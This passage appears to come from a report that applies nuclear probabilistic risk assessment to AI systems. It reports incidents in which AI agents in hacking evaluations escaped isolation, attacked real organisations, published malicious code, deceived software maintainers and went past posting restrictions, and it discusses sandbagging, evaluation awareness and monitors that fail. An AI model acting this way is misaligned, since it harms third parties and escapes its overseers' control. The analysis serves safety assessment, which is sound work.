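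The result is circular. No rule requires shutdown PRAs, so owners have little reason to build them. The standard's testers had trouble because data and accepted methods were scarce, and the requirement doesn't apply until the NRC endorses the standard. In 2000 the commissioners rejected the research on human error in shutdown as a separate task, and in 2018 human errors that start an accident were among the testers' main difficulties.

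### What plants must do in late 2026

The duties below follow the NRC's 2018 and 2020 guides. They may change, because Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 requires the agency to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026.

The owner of an operating plant with an older licence, issued under Part 50 of the regulations, has no general duty to produce a shutdown PRA. The owner must follow the plant's technical specifications and, under paragraph (a)(4) of the maintenance rule, assess and manage the risk of maintenance before starting work, including during an outage. Owners can use a colour scheme for this. The committee's 1997 objection to relying on the maintenance rule still applies in part, because the rule requires owners to manage the risk of each configuration but not to estimate the total risk across all of them. An owner who asks for a licence change under Regulatory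 Guide 1.174 must account for shutdown risk, but can do so qualitatively.

New plants face more. A company seeking certification of a standard design under Part 52 must describe its PRA and the results, and Pohida and Mitman report that the staff expect that PRA to cover all modes, including shutdown. A company with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, has further duties under section 50.71(h):

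- before first loading fuel, it must have a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA covering the modes and initiating events for which endorsed standards existed a year earlier;
- it must upgrade the PRA every four years to cover any standards endorsed since, again with a year's allowance;
- by the time it applies to renew the licence, the PRA must cover all modes and all initiating events, whether or not a standard exists.

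Only the last of these clearly requires a shutdown model as long as the endorsed standard covers only power operation. A combined licence allows 40 years of operation, so the owners of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, might not need an all-modes PRA until the 2050s. Companies that use the new Part 53 can propose other systematic methods, as the previous section described.

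The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, includes shutdown from the start. Its design requirements, SSR-2/1, call for designers to take account of a probabilistic analysis of all modes of operation, and its guide to Level 1 analysis, SSG-3, gives recommendations for low power and shutdown as well as full power. This scope does not depend on whether a regulator has endorsed a separate standard. The NRC considered SSG-3 when it revised Regulatory Guide 1.200, but IAEA standards bind a national regulator only if its government adopts them. The practical difference is largest for older American plants, which can operate for decades with a detailed PRA of power operation and only colour-coded ratings for everything else.

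## The operating modes and hazards of a deployed AI system

Nuclear assessors could start with full power as a reactor's normal state, but a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent normal state. At the same time, one copy may be answering a pupil's homework question, another may be rewriting a company's software, and a third, with its safeguards switched off, may be trying to break into a test network. An assessment of one of these uses covers the others only if somebody has shown that its findings apply to them.

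### What makes up an operating state

An AI system's operating state includes its stage. During training, the developer is still changing the model. During evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests it. During internal deployment, the developer uses it within the company, often before release. After public release, customers can use it. Within each stage, at least six other attributes affect what can go wrong. The three values given for each attribute are a simplification.

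| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and network access | None | Tools on an internal network | Open internet |
| Permissions | Read files | Change files in its own workspace | Administer shared systems |
| Safeguards switched off | None | Some | All |
| Length of run | Minutes | Hours | Days |
| Interacting agents | One | A few | Hundreds |
| Human supervision | A person approves sensitive actions | A monitor alerts a person during the run | A person reviews the run afterwards |

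Six attributes with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Four stages bring the total to 2,916, which is comparable to the thousands of potential states in reactor outages.

Analysts could group these combinations as they group outage states, by assigning each group the most dangerous conditions found in it. If they assume the longest run and the most agents throughout, 81 combinations remain per stage. Classifying safeguards only as "on" or "off", and supervision only as "during the run" or "afterwards", leaves 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36. A developer could also forbid some combinations, such as open internet access with safeguards off and nobody supervising the run. That ban would remove only three of the 36, but those may well be the most dangerous.

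Grouping has the same drawback here as at a reactor, because an analysis that assumes hundreds of agents throughout can't show the benefit of limiting their number. Analysts also have to know which value is the worst. Requiring a person to approve each sensitive action may not be the safest form of supervision, even though it looks like it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes long runs in which each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

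The weighting of states also has to change. A reactor is in one state at a time, so analysts weight each state by its share of the year. Copies of an AI model run in many states at once, so it makes more sense to count runs:

E = Σₛ Nₛ Σₕ p(h,s)

Here Nₛ is the number of runs per year in state s, p(h,s) is the small probability that hazard h causes serious harm in one of those runs, and E is the expected number of harmful events per year. Suppose a developer's public product performs 100 million runs a year, and one in 50 million causes serious harm. Its evaluation team performs 50,000 runs a year with safeguards off, and one in 25,000 of those causes serious harm. Each state contributes two expected harmful events a year, although evaluation accounts for only 0.05% of the runs.

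### Setting states against hazards

The ratings in this table are invented to show how an assessment might set out its scope. "Planted instructions" are text hidden in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it, a technique usually called prompt injection.

| Operating state | Deliberate misuse | Agent exceeds its task | Planted instructions | Mistake in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
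| Public chatbot, no tools, safeguards on | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Public coding agent, runs for hours | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Internal research agent, runs for days | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hacking evaluation, isolated, safeguards off | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Hacking evaluation, open internet, safeguards off | Low | High | High | High |

An analyst might reasonably drop "agent exceeds its task" for the chatbot, which has no tools. That reason doesn't apply to the other four rows, just as the watertight door in the earlier flood example protected the plant only while it was shut. A hacking evaluation planned as isolated can also become one with open internet access if somebody leaves a network connection open by mistake, and nobody will have assessed it as such.

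A low rating for misuse can also be wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic knew about the hazard and had a safeguard against it, but the safeguard did not cover this group of users.

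### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a systematic way to do this. Assessors start by searching for hazards under each of a fixed set of aspects of the system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its "affordances" (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the parts of society it could harm. This should turn up hazards that a list of commonly discussed harms would miss.

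Next, assessors trace risk pathways, the causal chains that lead from an aspect of the system to harm. They work in both directions, asking what a capability could lead to and what could have produced a given harm. For a coding agent on a company's servers, one pathway might start with skill at finding software flaws, which could give access to customer records and lead to fraud against the customers.

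Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in bands, which may span up to a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because new kinds of AI harm have no failure record for calculating a precise probability. Throughout, assessors record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning. They also use results from other methods, such as benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card with overall risk levels.

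Probability bands reflect assessors' uncertainty, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, its overall probability lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. That range spans a factor of 1,000, far more than the uncertainty range for mid-loop operation at Surry. Such an estimate can still separate a serious risk from a negligible one, but it would seldom show whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

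Affordances are the framework's closest category to operating states, since they cover tools and access. An assessor could therefore apply the framework to each group of states in turn and record the number of runs for each. But an assessor who applied it only to the public product would leave out evaluation and internal use, however carefully they traced the pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues see this danger in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. They warn that assessors who want a manageable argument may define a context narrower than the one in which people will use the system.

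Wisakanto and colleagues have made the workbook available to developers, evaluators and regulators. The workbook can be usable without its estimates being accurate. Two teams could usefully test it by assessing the same system separately and comparing their bands. Another useful test would be to compare old estimates with later incidents.

*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, lists weaknesses of the project's approach, probabilistic risk assessment. Probability estimates are subjective, so assessors may disagree, and new AI capabilities can make an assessment out of date. A thorough assessment also takes time and expertise that small organisations may not have. The method may miss unforeseen risks, and its categories may anchor assessors' thinking. Anchoring is hard to avoid because the categories that help assessors search widely also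 suggest where to stop. The page rates probabilistic risk assessment as the most balanced of the methods it compares, but this is the project's rating of its own approach.

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of what a state-by-state assessment would have had to catch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. Some agents gained internet access despite this isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on customer data.

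OpenAI had also meant to keep most agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Two of the investigators were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they said these tools were often unreliable. Their scope did not include the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

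OpenAI had treated isolation as a reason not to use other protections. It already used automated monitors to check the models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI designed the test after the event, and real runs might show a smaller difference. Even so, the figure suggests that a safety result for the public product is weak evidence of how the same model behaves under evaluation.

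Warning signs had appeared in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the evaluations resumed. BP had similarly failed to investigate earlier releases from the stack at Texas City.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts go off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the new safeguards.

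### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model's exercise was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the run with the widest reach, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

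A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the exercises, had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic believed they had no access and had told them so. The usual safeguards were off, which Anthropic considered safe only with proper containment. Nobody had chosen to run the models with internet access and without those safeguards. Wolf Creek's operators likewise did not know what they had connected when they opened the valves.

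In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It occurred in January 2026 and went undetected for about seven months, until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had already objected in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months.

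Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. In its later assessment, it concluded that this reasoning was biased. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript from Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents but would not correct the model's tendency to explain away evidence that systems are real.

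This was an untested mode. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The company had begun a large effort in April to strengthen its security, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes, "What this work missed was evaluations".

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, confirm the task can be solved, and monitor the run as it happens. It paused its outside hacking evaluations until these practices were in place.

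### 122 runs with the internet on

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' classifiers against hacking were off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

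Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and accepted it for earlier models. As models improved, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Ariane 5's engineers made a similar mistake when they kept an exemption that had been reasonable for Ariane 4. AISI also had no monitoring designed for the exercise, so the agents were active for three days before its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

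AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, notes that OpenAI disclosed two further cases on the same day. AISI's agents had internet access from the start and did not try to break out of their test environment, so "escaped" does not fit its case.

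### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI found a different problem in limited internal use of a research model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had been evaluated with tests designed for shorter runs. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but it got past restrictions on outside access and also posted them on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the post, but other people had already used the findings.

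OpenAI had assumed that its existing evaluations would reveal such behaviour, and its controls mostly checked one action at a time. It paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that tracks a whole run and can stop it. It then restored limited access. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. The replays did not reproduce the original conditions exactly, so they are modest evidence.

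This case most closely resembles how plants manage an operating mode they cannot fully model, because OpenAI kept the use small, monitored it and could stop it. OpenAI concluded more generally that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After a reset of its context (the text a model works from during a run), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training against planted instructions had contributed but was uncertain. If the reset also contributed, this was a transition risk, and an assessment covering only the periods before and after the reset would have missed it.

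### What the four main cases had in common

| Case | Internet access intended | Actual access | Safeguards | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | None | Agents gained it | Reduced | Reasoning monitors not running |
| Anthropic | None | Open by mistake | Classifiers off | No effective live monitoring |
| AISI | Open | Open | Classifiers off | General network security only |
| OpenAI, internal use | Restricted | Model got past limits | Mostly checks on single actions | Limited, monitored use |

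The organisations running the three evaluations had good reason to reduce the safeguards, because they wanted to know what the models could do without them. But they did not add equally strong monitoring to compensate. Nuclear planners also remove a safeguard when they take a pump out of service, but they use colour schemes that require them at least to count the remaining layers of protection. By that count, Anthropic's evaluations had one layer, the network configuration, and it was already missing when the runs began.

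The evaluations also shared an attribute missing from the list of six. Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, or appeared to have none. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent would have to go beyond the intended scope. In several runs of Anthropic's exercises, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the fictional target.

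The description of the state should include whether the task is impossible. Impossible tasks cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because some AISI agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. Adding this as a yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations from 729 to 1,458. An analyst who drew up the list in 2025 could easily have left it out, and grouping the other six attributes carefully would not have corrected the omission.

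### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

A reactor's operating states are set by its physical design and licence, but a developer can create a new state for an AI system by connecting another tool. A customer can do the same without telling the developer. The difference is partly one of degree, since a reactor also passes through too many configurations to list during an outage. AI developers even have an advantage over reactor operators, because they can use software to block any run whose settings are not on an approved list. This works only if the recorded settings are the real ones, and the Anthropic case shows that developers cannot assume they are.

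The lack of failure data is a more serious difficulty. A fault tree needs parts with known failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts. The components around the model are easier to analyse because people can test network barriers, permissions, monitors and human reviewers separately. A fault tree could combine these components even if it treated the model as a single part with a pessimistic failure probability.

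Developers also have far more records than nuclear analysts had of outages, but a failure rate measured in one operating state may not apply in another. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in 12. They counted different things and tested different sets of models, so the ratio of nearly 2,000 between the rates has no precise meaning, but it does suggest that a single failure rate for "AI agents" would be very misleading.

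Models also change faster than plants. A study of an AI model that took as long as the reference-plant study would be out of date before anyone finished it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A developer could assess the barriers once and repeat only the part that depends on the model. But each assessment also needs to state the capability level above which it expires, because AISI's old judgement stopped being valid even though its barriers had not changed.

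Copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Suppose a fault makes an agent misbehave in one run in 1,000, and a developer starts 1,000 runs a day. If the runs fail independently, about one misbehaves each day, and staff can probably deal with it. If the fault instead depends on a condition that affects every run on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 agents misbehave at once. Nuclear analysts already have methods for analyzing such common causes, and these could help here. Copies don't always misbehave together, though. Some agents that found the message board in July declined to take part.

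A defence can fail for the same reason as the model it guards. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true. Multiplying the model's failure probability by the monitor's would therefore underestimate the risk, as in the earlier case of the reactor crew and its faulty gauge. A monitor that checks network traffic instead of reasoning would be more independent of the model.

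Random-failure models fit least well when an agent searches for a way past a barrier. Unlike a blocked valve, an agent may try many other routes, and a developer may run it thousands of times. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through, 30,000 runs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once agents can share what they find, the chance for each remaining run is no longer 1 in 10,000.

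The closest nuclear equivalent is sabotage, and the American PRA standards have no ready-made method for assessing it. AI assessors can learn more from computer security, where testers already assume that an opponent will look for the weakest point. Assessors can then use event trees to work out what would follow if a barrier failed.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A pump that starts in a test will usually start in an accident if its condition has not changed, but a reactor crew may be more careful in a simulator than on a night shift, so PRA analysts have some experience with the problem. However, AI developers rely on tests for much of their evidence about a model, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world. Watching the model in limited real use, as OpenAI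 did, gives better evidence, but it requires giving the model access to real systems first.

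## Worst-case tests and full coverage in AI evaluation

The attributes in the previous section, together with whether the task is possible, give 1,458 combinations for each stage of an AI system's life. No developer can test a model in all of them. Many developers instead rely on one severe test, reasoning that if a model can't do a harmful task under the most favourable conditions, it can't do it under ordinary ones. This is a bounding analysis, and it needs the same kind of justification as one for a reactor.

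### The inability argument

Researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A particular harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, requires the ability to do a particular task.
2. Testers have removed the model's safeguards and given it at least as much help with the task as it would get in any deployment.
3. The model still fails.
4. The model therefore can't cause that harm in any deployment, so nobody has to test the deployments separately for it.

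*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises in more detail. A red team lists ways that users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Testers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of those tasks, and it still fails. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out ability, that the model stays incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding plans as the users and the model are.

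If the premises hold, the argument covers deployments nobody has listed, which most bounds cannot do. However, it works only for harms that someone has listed and that require a rare skill. For example, an agent with administrator permissions could delete a company's database through a simple mistake, and a test of its hacking ability would not measure that risk.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents a sample safety case for a widely used system. The core of the case is an inability argument, broken down into a series of capability "red lines" that the system must not cross. The paper explicitly does not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

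### Whether the test brings out the full ability

Under-elicitation is the failure to draw out everything a model can do. One common cause is a cap on how much compute an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covered seven benchmarks, reports that raising the cap changed both agents' measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to improve. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder, and newer models gained disproportionately from higher caps. A cap that was adequate for older models may therefore hide more of what newer models can do.

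Testing a model too few times has a similar effect. Failing all 20 attempts at a task doesn't show that a model cannot do it. A model with a true success rate of 1% would still fail all 20 about 82% of the time, and an attacker who could make 500 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company treats a one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Taken strictly, this undermines the inability argument, because a lower bound does not establish an upper limit. The framework nevertheless allows some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The two positions are compatible if the model fails tasks much easier than the harmful one, since better elicitation would then have to improve its performance greatly, but they are hard to reconcile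 if the model only narrowly fails.

A test can also be severe in some respects and lenient in others. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

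AISI had switched off the models' safeguards but had not given them a human guide or the best possible supporting software, either of which could have improved the results. However, nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a router error let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum abilities. That is reasonable for abilities, but the test does not establish a minimum success rate against a real company with staff watching its network.

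### What changes after the test

A finding that a model cannot do something applies only to the model as tested. Users may later connect it to new tools or better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and stores its notes. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also train it further (fine-tuning). In October 2026, AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

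*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) supports an example claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", with evidence that the system refuses forbidden requests across tested scenarios. That evidence is too weak for the claim because fine-tuning can remove refusals. The evidence better suits what the paper calls a control argument, in which the model could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it. A control argument needs extra premises, including that nobody steals the model's weights.

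New models also make evaluation results go out of date sooner. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It also reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If the harmful task would take a skilled person four times as long as the hardest task the current model can finish, and the doubling time is four months, the developer's next models will be able to complete the harmful task in eight months.

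The usual way to address changes to a model is to retest it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares early versions of developers' policies, found that they typically provided for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Retesting can cover changes the developer makes or hears about, but someone who runs a modified copy of an open-weight model has no duty to report the modification.

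### Many agents together

Testing one agent doesn't establish the most a group can do. Several agents can divide a task, try different routes, and build on what the others have found. During AISI's July incident, one agent left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and used them, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

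Testing the largest group a deployment allows would restore the bound, provided the developer can enforce that limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test of the company's own barriers, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

### Ability and inclination

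An inability argument is about capability, meaning what a model can do. It needs no evidence about propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, because a model that can't do something won't do it. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the argument no longer holds, and safety depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. Both vary with the operating state, so assessors need to examine the deployments that the argument had allowed them to skip.

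AI has reached that point in hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a complete attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI then said its safeguards had to cover two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action.

The worst-case method suits misuse better than unauthorised action. To study misuse, testers can switch off the refusals and classifiers and ask for the harmful result directly. They have no equivalent way to produce a model's worst unprompted behaviour. That behaviour may depend on the wording of the task, the length of the run or whether the task can be solved. A setting that makes one model misbehave may also have no effect on another.

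A developer needs both kinds of test because a test of maximum ability would not have revealed the problems found in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled its planned release in September 2026 because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on both problems.

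### Evaluation awareness

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, making an inability argument look sound when it isn't. It might also behave unusually well in a test of propensity.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, published a study of models that act covertly against instructions. During one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found that reasoning that they were in a test made models less likely to act covertly.

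Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it believes the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is about 4%, a small error. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. The 2025 level therefore need not have distorted results badly, unless the model recognised mainly the tests for the most dangerous behaviour. The rise during training is the greater concern. The 20.6% figure also leaves out any recognition that the model did not write down.

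Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with an open-source agent running in a sandbox (an isolated software environment) on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Fine-tuning a model to do the proxy tasks partly counters sandbagging, because it rewards the model for using the ability it might be hiding. It does not help with false good behaviour, because training a model to misbehave would not show how often it would have misbehaved without that training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says the results should be considered together with the findings on evaluation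 awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Treating a model as dangerous when nobody can rule it out

Developers have partly adapted to weak inability arguments by changing what they must do when those arguments fail. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have adequate safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to such harm, and the company must also have safeguards during its development.

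OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that they hadn't. By December 2025, it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. After further investigation, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

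This precaution only limits the consequences of underestimating the model by one level. It doesn't show that the safeguards for the higher level are good enough, and it takes effect only when somebody notices the ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools after the August finding. Some of that work had therefore gone on with less protection before then.

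Anthropic made a similar judgement about chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The company now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Treating a model as past CB-1 needs little proof, since a mistake leads only to unnecessary safeguards. Judging that the same model is still below CB-2 is an inability claim, which needs all the premises above. This claim is also unusually hard to test, because a proxy task for inventing a weapon can't have a known answer for testers to check against.

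### The September 2026 test of Astra

AISI tested the other pathway, unauthorised action, before Astra's public release. It put the model in a simulated security exercise with its hacking classifiers off and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

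AISI then reworded the task to explicitly limit the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

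The test shows that Astra can behave this way and that it did so more often than the two older models under the same conditions. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks, so the rate in the public product could be far lower than 29.2%, but a different exercise might produce a higher rate. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model that thinks its targets are fake might attack more freely or might behave better because it is being watched. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

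If a person denies the agent's permission requests, the run may end harmlessly. But a company that lets the agent work overnight with automatic replies recreates the condition in which AISI saw the attacks.

The absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages for the other two models are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6%.

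### Ten thousand runs without a failure

That limit of 6% comes from a standard calculation. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

In a hypothetical example, a developer samples 10,000 random runs from a coding agent's normal use and finds no serious failure. Customers let the agent work overnight with administrator permissions in one run in 1,000, so the sample contains ten runs in this mode.

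| Sample, with no failures | Runs | 95% upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All normal use | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Overnight mode, within that sample | 10 | 26% |
| Overnight mode, tested separately | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The overall limit of 0.03% is correct for the current mix of uses, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the overnight mode. Even if that mode failed 26% of the time, it would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate.

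If the mode becomes popular and its share rises from 0.1% to 10%, the overall failure rate could reach about 2.6%, nearly 90 times the original limit, even though the model has not changed. If 3,000 separate tests of the mode produce no failures, the limit on its failure rate falls to 0.1%, and at a 10% share it adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Collecting 3,000 overnight runs by sampling normal use at random would take about three million runs, so selecting the mode deliberately requires far fewer.

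These limits assume that the runs are independent and represent actual use. AI tests often break both assumptions. If the 3,000 runs repeat 30 tasks 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way on a given task, they count as only 30 runs and the limit is about 10%. If the model recognises the tests, they don't represent overnight use. The limits also assume that the developer notices every failure. If a reviewer misses half of them, each limit doubles.

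### Evidence from each stage of use

Because of these gaps, supporters of wider coverage want developers to test models in the states in which people use them, keep monitoring them afterwards, and learn from incidents.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. However, two Claude models often refused some of the work, and a refused task provides no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged it. The result is useful to a company planning that kind of internal deployment, but much less useful to a bank using the same models for customer service.

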